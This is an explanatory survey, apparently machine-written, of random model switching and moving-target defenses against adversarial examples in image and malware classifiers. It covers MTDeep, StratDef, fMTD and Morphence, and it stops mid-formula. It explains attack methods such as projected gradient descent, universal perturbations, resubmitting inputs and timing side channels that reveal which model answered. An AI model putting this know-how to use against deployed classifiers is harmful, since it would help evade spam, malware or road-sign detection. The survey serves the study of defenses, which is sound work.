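# Random model switching and moving-target defenses for neural classifiers

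## What is random model switching, and why might it protect a classifier?

Random model switching is a defense for machine-learning classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as images, emails or executable files into categories. The defender trains a pool of several classifiers, called members, for the same task and draws one at random to answer each query. The draw doesn't depend on the input, so a given member is as likely to be drawn for a doctored image as for an unaltered one.

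Suppose a road-sign system classifies each image with one of two models, A and B, chosen at random with even odds. An attacker who has a copy of A alters the pixels in an image of a stop sign until A classifies it as a speed limit sign. The attacker can't know beforehand which model the system will use. If B still recognizes the stop sign, the attack works only when the system draws A, which is half the time, but a change that fools both models works every time. Much of the research on these defenses concerns how often an attacker can find a change that fools both.

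### Attacks, budgets and risk

The altered stop sign is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. If x is the original input, y its correct label, f the classifier and δ the change, or perturbation, then the attacker wants f(x + δ) ≠ y. With no limit on δ, the attacker could just paste in a picture of a different sign, so researchers set a perturbation budget, usually a bound ε on some norm of δ. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) uses a budget of 8/255 on small color photographs, so the attacker may move each color value of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255.

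A white-box attacker knows the models in full, including their weights, while a black-box attacker sees only their answers. White-box attackers usually use projected gradient descent (PGD), which grew out of a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method. The one-step attack computes how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. *Soft Learning* (2026) gives the formula for this shift as δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL). PGD takes many smaller steps of this kind and moves back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step exceeds the budget.

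The standard defense for a single model is adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on adversarial examples generated against it during training. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) points out that an attacker may still succeed with an attack that the training did not include. Dbouk and Shanbhag count adversarial training among the defenses that nobody has broken, but they call its robustness unsatisfactory compared with the same networks' accuracy on clean images. Many researchers concluded that one network lacks the capacity to resist every allowed perturbation and that several networks might do better. Running all of them takes more computation, though, and the best deterministic ensembles that Dbouk and Shanbhag review need four to five times as much as a single model. Random switching runs only one member per query, so its appeal includes lower computation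 as well as unpredictability.

To say how safe a random classifier is, one has to fix who moves first. A pool together with the probabilities of drawing each member is a randomized ensemble. If member fᵢ has probability αᵢ, its adversarial risk is

η(α) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over allowed δ of Σᵢ αᵢ · 1{fᵢ(x + δ) ≠ y} ].

The indicator 1{…} equals one when member i misclassifies x + δ and zero otherwise, so the sum is the probability that the drawn member misclassifies x + δ. The maximum is outside the sum because the attacker, who knows the members and their probabilities, must choose one perturbation before the system draws a member. The expectation averages the result over inputs. Robust accuracy is one minus this risk.

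It matters a great deal whether the attacker chooses a perturbation before or after the model is drawn. Suppose the defender draws model A or B with equal probability, and an image has one perturbation that fools A and another that fools B, but none that fools both. An attacker who chooses before the draw can fool the classifier on that image with probability at most one half. If the attacker could see the draw first, that probability would be 1.

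### Where the idea comes from

In network security, a moving-target defense changes a system's configuration so that an attacker's knowledge of it becomes outdated. *Moving Target Defense* (Jajodia, Ghosh and colleagues, 2011) collects early work on the approach. Its premise is that the attacker of a fixed system has an advantage, because they can study it at leisure and need to find only one vulnerability, while the defender has to protect everything all the time. Changing the system is supposed to reverse that advantage by forcing the attacker to keep studying it again.

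Address-space randomization is the most widely used example. Many exploits that corrupt a program's memory require the attacker to know exactly where some piece of code or data sits. The operating system therefore places these pieces at random locations, so an attacker can't reuse an address from one machine on another. *Finding Focus in the Blur of Moving-Target Techniques*, a survey by Okhravi, Hobson and colleagues (2014), describes a system closer to model switching. It keeps a pool of virtual web servers with different software, such as Microsoft's server on Windows and Apache on Linux, and sends each incoming request to one of them at random. Timers and anomaly detectors also swap servers in and out of rotation.

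Security researchers worked out the limits of this reasoning before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, a chapter of the same book, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011) model an attack as a sequence in which the attacker probes the system, builds an exploit and launches it. Changing the configuration helps if it happens after the probing and before the launch ends. It hardly helps against an attacker who guesses configurations until one works, because re-randomizing after every guess only means that the attacker may repeat wrong guesses, which at most doubles the expected time to succeed.

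The gain is larger when the attacker must gather a secret piece by piece, but it depends mostly on the defender changing the secret often enough. In their example, the secret is four bytes long and the attacker finds one byte at a time, so the attacker breaks a fixed system within 1,024 probes. If the defender changes the secret every 4 probes, the attacker's chance of success after 1,024 probes is about six orders of magnitude lower than if the defender changes it every 100. At intervals of 50 or 100 probes, the attacker's chance soon passes 90%.

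Two of the security failures apply to classifiers almost unchanged. The first is that some exploits work on a whole set of configurations. For instance, an attacker can place a long run of do-nothing instructions before malicious code, so that a jump landing anywhere in the run still reaches the code. The equivalent for a pool of classifiers is a joint perturbation, a single change within the budget that fools several members at once. The second failure, described by Okhravi and colleagues, is that switching can help the attacker. Moving an application among different platforms helps the defender if the attacker must bring down all of them. But if a brief foothold on any one platform is enough, moving makes the attack easier, because an exploit for any platform in the set will eventually work. Switching classifiers likewise helps an attacker who can resubmit the same altered image until a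 member it fools is selected.

These defenses rest on the assumption that an attack built for one configuration fails on another. In network security, the designer can sometimes guarantee this. Evans and colleagues describe running two copies of a program side by side, one using only memory addresses that begin with 0 and the other only addresses that begin with 1, so no single absolute address is valid in both. Training two classifiers on the same task gives no such guarantee. They give the same output on nearly every ordinary input, and whether their outputs differ on the attacker's inputs has to be tested. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that adversarial examples made on one retrained copy of a detector still worked on the deployed one, which is reason to doubt that they will differ.

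### Randomized classifiers before deep learning

Researchers tried randomization on spam filters well before they tried it on neural networks. *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2008) models an attacker who weighs costs against gains. In its example, the system chooses between a lenient filter and a strict one with equal probability. Getting a certain message through is worth 5 to the spammer. Rewriting it enough to pass the lenient filter costs 3, and enough to pass both costs 6.

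A spammer who knows that the lenient filter is running can spend 3 on a rewrite that beats it and come out 2 ahead. One who knows that the strict filter is running leaves the message alone, because beating that filter would bring a loss of 1 (5 − 6). A spammer who knows only that each filter is equally likely to be running expects to lose 0.5 on the rewrite that beats only the lenient filter (0.5 × 5 − 3) and 1 on the rewrite that beats both. That spammer also leaves the message alone, and either filter catches it. Not knowing which filter is running has therefore deterred an attack that would have beaten the lenient one.

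This example assumes that every change carries a penalty for the spammer. Modern work on adversarial examples mostly replaces the penalty with a budget, a limit within which changes carry no penalty. With a budget of 4, the smaller rewrite gets past the random draw half the time but never gets past the strict filter alone. With a budget of 6, all of these defenses fail. The random draw does not beat the strict filter alone in either case, although the strict filter labels more of the input space as spam and may therefore catch more legitimate mail.

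Their experiment used SpamAssassin, a filter that adds up the scores of 619 separate rules. They trained 100 different sets of weights for those rules, each on 1,000 randomly sampled emails, and let the filter use any set with equal probability. The simulated spammer knew all 100 sets and their probabilities. The filter missed 0.97% of unmodified spam on average. This rose to 19.55% when the spammer also knew which set was in use, and to 11.21% when the spammer did not. The false alarm rate stayed at 0.69% throughout because the spammer could not alter legitimate mail.

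The drop from 19.55% to 11.21% is more than three times the standard deviation across the weight sets, so it is unlikely to come from a few bad sets. However, Biggio and colleagues only simulated the attack on rule scores. They let the spammer lower any rule's score for a penalty equal to the reduction, and never rewrote an actual email. They note that this favors the attacker. The simulation also assumes the penalty per change that the deterrence depends on.

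Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, explicitly link moving-target defense to training several classifiers and switching among them at random for each input. Their attacker starts without the models and reverse-engineers them by collecting inputs with the system's answers and fitting a copy. They prove that if a type of classifier can be learned efficiently from labeled data, an attacker can also efficiently learn a single fixed classifier of that type from its answers.

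Switching spoils the copy somewhat. Say two classifiers disagree on a fraction Δ of inputs and the system uses the first with probability p. The attacker's best copy matches one of them, and it is wrong whenever the system draws the other on an input where the two disagree. Copying the likelier classifier keeps that error down to

Δ · min(p, 1 − p).

Choosing between the two classifiers with even odds maximizes the error of the attacker's copy at Δ/2, where Δ is how often the classifiers disagree. But Δ cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, because when they disagree on a two-way question, one of them must be wrong. Two filters that each err on 2% of inputs disagree on at most 4%, so the attacker's copy is wrong at most 2% of the time. This limit shrinks as the classifiers become more accurate. In their tests on the Enron collection of emails, with two filters trained on separate halves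 of the features, switching made the copy worse, but the advantage faded as the filters got more training data.

They then asked how often the defender should use each classifier. If the defender gives weight β to the attacker's copying error and 1 − β to the system's own error without any attack, it should choose between the two classifiers with equal probability when Δβ > (1 − β)(ε₁ − ε₂), where ε₁ and ε₂ are the error rates of the worse and the better classifier. When the inequality is reversed, the defender should always use the better one. Intermediate probabilities are optimal only in an exact tie, which surprised them, since one might expect the probabilities to shift gradually toward the better classifier.

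The same split appears when they model the attack itself. The defender does best to pick between the classifiers with equal probability when an attacker crafts one input to evade a chosen classifier. If the attacker instead tampers indiscriminately with a broad class of inputs, the defender usually does best to always run the more accurate classifier.

Random switching gives little protection in the targeted case. The defender's error under attack is 1 − Δ/2, so with the two good filters above the attacker still succeeds at least 98% of the time. This figure depends on a strong assumption that an input made to evade one classifier also evades the other with probability 1 − Δ, meaning that the classifiers disagree as often on hostile inputs as on ordinary ones. Vorobeychik and Li also mention a more capable attacker, who knows enough about all the classifiers to look for an input that every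 one of them gets wrong. Such an input always succeeds, whatever the probability of choosing each classifier. They set this attack aside because it was unclear how hard those inputs would be to find.

### Three designs that share the name

*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) brought the per-query draw to deep neural networks and called it moving-target defense. Other researchers have used the name for rather different systems, which can be grouped by what changes and how many members run.

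With one random draw per query, the pool of models stays fixed and only the chosen model runs. Some recent systems draw several models at once. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) train each classifier on its own subset of the input features, and a few randomly chosen classifiers answer each query.

Pool renewal replaces the models in the pool after a set time or number of queries. Between renewals, the system may be predictable. Rashid and Such (2023), in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, call such a system hybrid. It gives the same file the same verdict until some condition, such as a used-up query budget, triggers a change.

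A vote or confidence rule runs several models on the input and compares their answers. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, combine such a rule with renewal, so that a car's computer trains new models while it is idle, takes their majority answer and treats strong disagreement as a sign of attack. To save time, it can run the models one after another and stop once confidence in the answer is high enough. They consider drawing one model at random for each query from a small, known pool a weak moving-target defense, partly because an attacker might find one input that misleads every model in the pool, and partly because a single answer gives no warning of an attack.

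All of these differ from an averaged ensemble, which runs every member on every input, adds up their scores for each category and reports the category with the highest total.

| Design | Members run per query | Does a repeated input get the same answer? | What a fully informed attacker still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw per query | One | Not always | Which member will answer |
| Pool renewal | One or more | Possibly not after a renewal | The newly made members |
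| Vote or confidence rule, fixed pool | Several or all | Yes | Nothing |
| Averaged ensemble | All | Yes | Nothing |

With three members, drawing one at random is less accurate than a majority vote if a perturbation fools one member, but more accurate if it fools two. When one is fooled, the vote is still right every time, while an even draw is wrong a third of the time. When two are fooled, the vote is always wrong, while the draw is still right a third of the time.

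### What the defender may keep secret

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, security engineers assume that the attacker knows how the system works, and they rely only on a small secret that is easy to replace. A defense that fails once attackers understand its design won't protect anyone for long, because attackers buy the product, extract the software or, as Sengupta and colleagues assume, watch the answers long enough to work out the odds of each model being used.

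*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) applies the principle to classifiers and allows a defense to keep a secret only if the defender can efficiently generate a new one after a leak and an attacker can't extract it through queries. Randomness drawn fresh for each answer meets these conditions, provided the attacker knows its distribution. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) also distinguishes the random values a system draws from their distribution.

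For random model switching, this leaves only the draw secret. A fair test gives the attacker every member's weights and the probabilities αᵢ, as in the formula for adversarial risk. Renewal also relies on keeping the current members' weights secret. Song and colleagues argue that stealing those weights would take physical access to the car, and that anyone with such access has more direct ways to cause harm. Retraining replaces a leaked model, but it is less clear whether an attacker could extract one through queries, given how readily Vorobeychik and Li's attacker learns from answers.

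Response times can reveal which model was drawn. Sengupta and Chowdhary (2026), in *ε-Indistinguishability in Moving Target Defense*, rotated a cloud service among four versions of the Python interpreter and timed the responses from another machine in the same cloud region. One version answered 0.378 milliseconds more slowly than the rest, so an attacker could identify it but not tell the other three apart. Neural networks of different sizes also take different times to run. If a new model is drawn for every query, timing reveals only which one has just answered, which is too late to help with that query. But an attacker could use the timing to sort the answers by model and copy each model separately, which would eliminate the copying error that Vorobeychik and Li attribute to switching.

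## How should the defender choose which model answers?

Choosing each model with equal probability sends as many queries to a weak model as to a strong one. Sengupta and colleagues designed MTDeep to find better probabilities. They treat the choice as a game and compute the probabilities from a table of how well each model does against each known attack. They posted a first version in 2017 and published a much revised one in 2019. The fullest results are in Sengupta's 2020 doctoral thesis, *The What, When, and How of Strategic Movement in Adversarial Settings*.

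### The game behind MTDeep

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other (the follower) observes it and responds. The defender leads here, because a classifier has to be running before anyone can attack it. The defender commits to the probability of drawing each member, but each draw stays secret. Sengupta and colleagues write xₙ for the probability of drawing member n, which was αᵢ in the formula for adversarial risk. They use α for the probability that an input comes from an attacker.

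The game is also Bayesian, meaning that the defender doesn't know which type of follower it faces. A legitimate user can only submit an unaltered image. The defender then earns the drawn member's accuracy on clean images, so it earns 98 points if that network is right 98% of the time. An attacker chooses one attack from a fixed list. If that attack fools the drawn member on 70% of images, the attacker earns 70 points and the defender earns the other 30. The attacker has white-box access to every member and knows the probability that each will be drawn.

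Let cₙ be the accuracy of member n on clean images and E(n, a) the percentage of images on which attack a fools it. The defender looks for the probabilities that maximize

(1 − α) · Σₙ xₙcₙ + α · minₐ Σₙ xₙ(100 − E(n, a)).

The first sum is the average accuracy for legitimate users. The second is the average accuracy under attack, minimized over the listed attacks because the attacker will pick the one that lowers this mixture's accuracy most. The attacker gains nothing by randomizing too, since some single attack always does at least as well as any mixture of attacks. Sengupta solves the problem as a mixed-integer quadratic program, but a simpler linear program would give the same answer because the attacker's gain is the defender's loss.

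The defender has to choose α, and Sengupta suggests that the right value depends on the application. A bank that reads handwritten amounts on cheques should set it high, while a service that captions social media photos for visually impaired people hardly needs to consider attackers.

### A worked example with handwritten digits

Sengupta trained a fully connected network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), a convolutional network (CNN) and a hierarchical recurrent network (HRNN) on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The attacker has nine attacks, three made for each network using the one-step fast gradient attack, PGD and DeepFool. DeepFool searches for the nearest boundary between categories and pushes the image across it.

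At α = 1, when every input is an attack, MTDeep picks the MLP 20% of the time, the CNN 13% and the HRNN 67%. The table shows the percentage of attacked images that each network classifies correctly, followed by the average if each network is picked equally often and the average with MTDeep's probabilities.

| Attack | MLP | CNN | HRNN | Even draw | MTDeep's draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, made for MLP | 3.1 | 55.1 | 25.1 | 27.8 | 24.6 |
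| One-step, made for CNN | 20.4 | 10.3 | 27.2 | 19.3 | 23.7 |
| One-step, made for HRNN | 38.9 | 71.4 | 11.4 | 40.6 | 24.7 |
| DeepFool, made for MLP | 1.5 | 98.9 | 95.4 | 65.3 | 77.1 |
| DeepFool, made for CNN | 89.8 | 0.9 | 83.2 | 57.9 | 73.8 |
| DeepFool, made for HRNN | 93.8 | 98.6 | 3.7 | 65.3 | 34.0 |
| PGD, made for MLP | 0 | 78 | 23 | 33.7 | 25.6 |
| PGD, made for CNN | 49 | 0 | 51 | 33.3 | 44.0 |
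| PGD, made for HRNN | 61 | 90 | 0 | 50.3 | 23.9 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19.3 | 23.7 |

Any single network has zero accuracy in the worst case, because the attacker can use the PGD attack made for it. Picking a network uniformly at random gets 19.3% in the worst case, and MTDeep gets 23.7%. Random guessing among the digits would get 10%, so MTDeep is still too inaccurate to rely on under attack. Sengupta and colleagues said in 2017 that they did not intend it to be used alone.

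The last two columns show why the best odds tend to make the strongest attacks about equally effective. Against an even draw, the attacker's best choice is the one-step attack made for the CNN. The HRNN resists that attack better than the other two networks, so the defender should draw it more often. But drawing the HRNN more often also makes attacks on it more effective. Under the PGD attack made for the HRNN, accuracy falls from 50.3% with an even draw to 23.9% with MTDeep's, and it would reach zero if the HRNN answered every query. The defender should stop shifting toward the HRNN when this attack does as much damage as the one made for the CNN, because moving the odds either way from that point gives the attacker a better option. With MTDeep's draw, five of the nine attacks end up within two points of each other. The other four are weaker, so the attacker has no reason to use them.

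The odds are less precise than they look because Sengupta, to save time, ran PGD on only 100 test images, compared with all 10,000 for the one-step and DeepFool attacks. The HRNN's large share depends partly on the PGD figures, which could easily be off by several percentage points.

The choice of α hardly matters on MNIST. All three networks classify between 98.3% and 99.1% of clean images correctly, so the defender loses less than one percentage point of clean accuracy by sometimes using a less accurate network. Under these payoffs, mixing is worthwhile once attacks make up about 1% of the inputs.

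The 2017 version listed only three attacks on MNIST, all one-step. Its best probabilities for choosing each network were 0.274, 0.061 and 0.665, which left 70% of attacked images misclassified, compared with 76% for choosing evenly and 88.4% for the best single network. With the longer list of attacks, MTDeep misclassifies 76% of attacked images and each network on its own misclassifies 100%. MTDeep's accuracy under attack fell, but its advantage over a single network grew from 18 points to 24, mainly because the new attacks were so effective against the networks they were made for.

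### Larger networks and adversarially trained ones

Sengupta also tested MTDeep with six well-known networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Making a separate perturbation for every photograph would have taken too long, so the attacker used universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single pattern, computed once for a given network, that fools the network when added to most images. Each perturbation changed pixel values by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

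At α = 1, MTDeep draws VGG-19 40.1% of the time, GoogLeNet 24.1%, ResNet-152 18.7% and CaffeNet 17.1%, and never uses VGG-F or VGG-16. It classifies 42% of attacked images correctly, compared with 22% for the best single network, VGG-19, against the pattern made for it. Four of the six patterns are almost exactly equalized, each leaving MTDeep's accuracy at 41.9%. Drawing the networks with equal probability would give 35% on the same payoffs.

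With these odds, average accuracy on clean images is 91.7%, compared with 95.5% for ResNet-152, which the defender would use for every query if they expected no attacks. Mixing is better than using ResNet-152 alone only once α passes about 5%, because these networks differ more in clean accuracy than the ones for MNIST. The 42% figure is also for a fairly weak attacker, who can't adapt the pattern to the image.

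The results for adversarially trained networks changed completely between versions of the paper. In 2017, Sengupta and colleagues trained the three MNIST networks on one-step adversarial examples, then attacked them with one-step attacks and a stronger iterative one. The CNN alone misclassified at most 20% of attacked images. An even draw did worse, at 23%, because it sent a third of the queries to the HRNN, which the iterative attack fooled 40% of the time. By the same payoffs, the best odds would have been about 60% for the CNN and 40% for the MLP, with an error of 16%. (The 2017 version reports about 24% for MTDeep, which looks like the figure for the even draw.) The iterative attack was run on only 20 images, so the gap between 20% and 23% is less than one image. Still, the arithmetic shows that adding a weak network to an even draw can give the system a higher error under attack than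 its best network has alone.

The later version has no such reversal. Sengupta trained the networks with ensemble adversarial training, which uses one-step adversarial examples made against several networks, and then used all nine attacks. The best single network classified 4.4% of attacked images correctly, and MTDeep about 55%. Choosing each network with equal probability would give 51%. The training gave little protection against DeepFool and PGD attacks made for the same network, but those attacks mostly failed on the other networks. For example, DeepFool examples made for the MLP cut its accuracy to 1.5% but left the other two networks above 96%. Sengupta doesn't know why the training reduced transfer, the success of an adversarial example against a model it wasn't made for.

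### Differential immunity

Switching can't help if some attack fools every member equally often. Sengupta and colleagues wanted a score for how far a pool is from that situation, and they called it differential immunity:

δ = minₐ [ (maxₙ E(n, a) − minₙ E(n, a) + 1) / (maxₙ E(n, a) + 1) ].

For each attack, the numerator compares its success rates against the members it fools most and least often. The denominator lowers the score of more damaging attacks, and the added ones prevent division by zero. The pool's score is the lowest score for any attack, and it lies between 0 and 1.

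For the three MNIST networks, the worst attack is the one-step attack made for the CNN. It fools the CNN on 89.72% of images, the MLP on 79.61% and the HRNN on 72.76%. The score is therefore (89.72 − 72.76 + 1) / (89.72 + 1), or 0.198, which Sengupta lists as 0.19. The score was 0.29 with the three attacks used in the 2017 version.

Sengupta and colleagues wrote on a 2019 conference poster that when attacks transfer less between networks, differential immunity is higher and the gains are larger. The gain is MTDeep's accuracy under attack minus that of the best single network. Their four pools of networks fit this pattern only loosely.

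| Pool | Differential immunity | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.11 | 21.8 |
| MNIST | 0.19 | 23.7 |
| ImageNet | 0.34 | 20.7 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.78 | 50.3 |

The adversarially trained pool has by far the highest score and the largest gain, but ImageNet has the second-highest score and the smallest gain. Sengupta and colleagues reply that 20 points mean more with 1,000 categories than with ten. The ImageNet score is also doubtful, because applying the formula to the published payoffs gives 0.40.

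Under this formula, a weak attack that no attacker would choose can also lower a pool's immunity. An attack that fools every member on 9% of images scores (9 − 9 + 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.1, lower than any pool in the table, but adding it to the list would not change the best odds or the accuracy under attack. A defender who has the fooling rates needed for the score can use them to solve the game and get the accuracy directly.

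### What the guarantee covers

MTDeep is guaranteed to do at least as well as its best member, because the defender can always put all the probability on that member. This guarantee covers only the attacks in the table, and a real attacker can use others.

Even if the list is complete, the attacker in the game has to use the same attack on every image. Suppose one attack fools all the members on half the images, and a second fools them all on the other half. Each has a fooling rate of 50%, but an attacker who picks the right one for each image succeeds every time. Adversarial risk accounts for this because it takes the worst perturbation for each input before averaging. MTDeep instead averages each attack's results over all the images and then takes the worst attack. The 23.7% on MNIST is therefore an upper limit on the pool's robust accuracy, and the true figure may be much lower.

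A more serious gap is that the table includes no attack that searches for a single perturbation to fool all the networks at once. Each attack was made for one network, and any effect on the others is accidental. That effect is already large. Under the one-step attack made for the CNN, the accuracies of the three MNIST networks add up to 57.9%, so at most 57.9% of the images are classified correctly by at least one network. All three are wrong on the remaining images, which make up at least 42.1% of the total, and no choice of odds helps with those. An attack designed to fool all three would presumably succeed on even more images.

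Sengupta accepts that the game does not cover unlisted attacks. The defender can add such an attack to the table and compute new odds, or retrain the models against it, but the attacker may then find another. The thesis leaves open whether this process settles. Finding the best odds against every perturbation within the budget is a different and harder problem.

### Choosing the members as well as the odds

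MTDeep assumes that its set of models has already been chosen. *StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022), which protects Android and Windows malware detectors, adds a stage that selects the models. The candidates are decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and neural networks, some of which already have a defense such as adversarial training.

They test each candidate on datasets in which the share of adversarial examples rises from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, and they repeat this for attackers of different strengths. At each level, a candidate gets a consideration score:

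accuracy + F1 + AUC − false positive rate − false negative rate.

F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malware caught, and AUC measures how well the model's scores separate malicious programs from harmless ones. A defender who cares most about false alarms can change the weights. The Best selection rule takes the five highest-scoring candidates at each level. The Variety rule takes the highest-scoring candidate from each family, in the hope that attacks transfer less between different kinds of model. Variety did slightly better in tests.

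Rashid and Such then compare three ways of setting each member's chance of answering a query. The first is a Stackelberg game like MTDeep's, except that the payoffs multiply each attack's success rate by the number of usable examples it produced. This matters because an altered program must still work, and some attacks produce few examples that do. The second ranks the members by consideration score and makes the chances proportional to rank, so with five members the best answers 5 queries in 15 and the worst 1 in 15. The third gives every member the same chance, and it performed worst.

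Against the strongest attacker, the game put all its probability on at most 30% of the selected models, while the ranking used all of them and did about as well. At the highest attack level, StratDef reached up to 52.6% accuracy on the Android data, compared with at most 30% for a majority vote of the same models. But some single models with heavy adversarial training also passed 50%, and Rashid and Such used the same attack datasets to set the odds and to test them. They also describe a tradeoff in pool size. An attacker can more easily work out what a small pool contains, but with a large pool the defender is more likely to draw a model that the attack fools, unless the models fail on different inputs.

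## How are large or changing pools of models made?

MTDeep's pool for handwritten digits has only three networks, so an attacker with copies of all three has time to study each one. Other designs use larger pools, or replace the models before the attacker has finished studying them. Training every model from scratch would take a lot of computation, so most of these designs make altered copies of one trained network, or train a set of parts and combine them in many ways. But models that start from the same weights or share parts may also share weaknesses.

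### Private copies of a factory model

Song and colleagues designed their system, fMTD, for cars that leave the factory with a trained network, the base model. They assume that attackers can get this network because every car of the same type carries it, so each car's computer makes its own altered copies. To make a copy, it adds to each weight a random number between w·min(M) and w·max(M), where M is the weight's matrix and w, usually 0.2, sets the noise strength. It then retrains the copy on the original training images until accuracy on held-out images has not improved for five passes through the data.

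A copy needs less training than a new network because it starts close to a good solution. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories, copies with light noise needed 11 passes through the training data, compared with 44 for a new network. Making 20 copies of a road-sign classifier took about 45 minutes on a small computing board made for uses such as cars.

Song and colleagues tested the copies with the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for the smallest change that makes a network give a wrong answer. They computed the attack on the base model and fooled it every time. The same images fooled a newly trained network with the same architecture 7% of the time for handwritten digits and road signs and 17% for CIFAR-10. With 20 copies and enough noise, the majority answer was right for 98% of the attacked images on CIFAR-10 and on road signs. The copies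 did worse on digits, although networks trained from scratch resisted nearly all the attacks there. Starting from the base model saves time, but the copies seem to keep some of its weaknesses.

The system can also use disagreement among the copies to detect attacks. If any disagreement counts as an attack, 20 copies detect more than 90% of attacks, compared with about half for three copies. This rule also flags more than 20% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but requiring only 60% agreement lowers that to between 5% and 10%. For road signs, the system could stop almost every attack while asking the driver about one clean sign in 25, provided the driver never misreads a sign. If the system runs the copies one after another and stops early, it needs between 3 and 8 of the 20 on average, depending on how much agreement it requires.

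In these tests the attacker knows the base model, the training data and the method, but not the random numbers. Such an attacker could make 20 copies by the same method and look for a change that fools all of them. Song and colleagues allow for attackers who train their own models, but they computed their attacks only on the base model. They also let the attack stop as soon as the base model gave the wrong answer, even by a narrow margin. When they required a wider margin, the changes became larger and fooled a new network more often. The 98% was therefore measured on small changes designed to fool only the base model. Song, Yan and Tan later developed the system further under the name DeepMTD.

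EI-MTD, which Qian and colleagues proposed in 2020, makes its models by distillation, in which a small student network learns to reproduce the output of a large teacher network. *Morphence* (Amich and Eshete, 2021) describes the teacher as running in the cloud and the students as running on small devices with little computing power. An extra term in the training objective makes the students differ, and a Stackelberg game like MTDeep's sets the probability of using each student. The developer can adversarially train the teacher once, and the students inherit both its robustness and its lower accuracy on clean images.

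### Morphence: a pool with an expiry limit

To avoid that loss of accuracy, Amich and Eshete adversarially trained only some of the students. Their system, Morphence, makes each student in three steps.

1. It adds random noise from a Laplace distribution to the base model's weights. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero, so most weights hardly move.
2. It retrains the student on its own altered version of the training images, for example with the images shifted or rotated. If the student stays much less accurate than the base model, Morphence starts again with less noise.
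3. It adversarially trains some of the students. In the main tests this was 5 out of 10 for handwritten digits and 8 or 9 out of 10 for CIFAR-10.

Morphence runs all ten students on every query and returns the answer of the most confident one. Amich and Eshete expected the adversarially trained students to be more confident on altered images and the others on clean ones. The choice is deterministic, so the same image always gets the same answer until the pool changes. Each query takes ten times the computation of running one student.

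The pool expires after a set number of queries, Q, and a new one takes over. The system must never run out of new pools, so if K pools are waiting, each query takes time t and making a pool takes time T, then

K · Q · t > T.

A smaller Q gives the attacker less time with each pool, but the defender must then train pools faster or keep more in reserve. Amich and Eshete used a limit of 1,000 queries because they had 5,000 test images and five ready-made pools, not because of how many queries an attack needs.

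To test renewal, the first pool was attacked using only its answers, and the successful images were then sent to the other four pools. On handwritten digits, about 87% of those images failed against the other pools. On CIFAR-10, only about 21% failed, so an attacker could reuse most of them after each renewal.

*Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) changed how the system picks a student. A detector measures how far an image lies from the training images. If the image is farther away than 90% of clean images (95% in a looser setting), the system uses the prediction of the most confident adversarially trained student. Otherwise, it uses the prediction of the most confident remaining student.

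The table gives the percentage of images that each system classified correctly, with 9 of 10 students adversarially trained for CIFAR-10 and the 90% setting for Morphence-2.0.

| Images and attack | Undefended model | Adversarially trained model | Morphence | Morphence-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attack | 99.7 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| Digits, one-step | 10.0 | 42.4 | 71.4 | 86.5 |
| Digits, PGD | 0.3 | 4.1 | 58.0 | 94.1 |
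| Digits, C&W | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 83.6 | 75.4 | 82.7 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-10, one-step | 20.0 | 36.6 | 38.8 | 46.8 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 10.1 | 14.5 | 10.3 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-10, C&W | 1.3 | 1.3 | 40.9 | 44.7 |

These results measure how well attacks transfer, because Amich and colleagues computed the one-step, PGD and C&W attacks on the base model, which is not in the pool, and then sent the images to the pool. C&W appears not to harm Morphence because the attack's small, finely tuned changes seldom work on other networks.

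A smaller experiment tested the copying without adversarial training. With four students classifying handwritten digits, accuracy was about 91% under the C&W attack but only about 18% under the one-step attack, where the undefended model scored 10%. Noise, retraining and choosing the most confident student therefore added only about eight points against the one-step attack, which transfers well between models.

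The 2021 tests did not include PGD. When Amich and colleagues added it, Morphence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.3%, about the same as random guessing. Almost all the PGD images had gone to students without adversarial training, presumably because those students gave their wrong answers with high confidence.

The detector fixes this for the attacks in the table, but they were unusually easy to detect. Their perturbation budget was 0.3, which is about 77 steps out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual. That is nearly ten times the 8 steps that researchers commonly allow on such photographs. The attacks were also computed without the detector, so they weren't designed to stay under its threshold. And with 9 of 10 students adversarially trained, only one student classifies images that look clean, so an altered image that gets past the detector always goes to that same student until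 the pool is renewed.

Amich and Eshete also measured how often an image that fools one student fools another. They average this rate over all pairs of students:

1/(n(n − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ N(i → j)/N(i),

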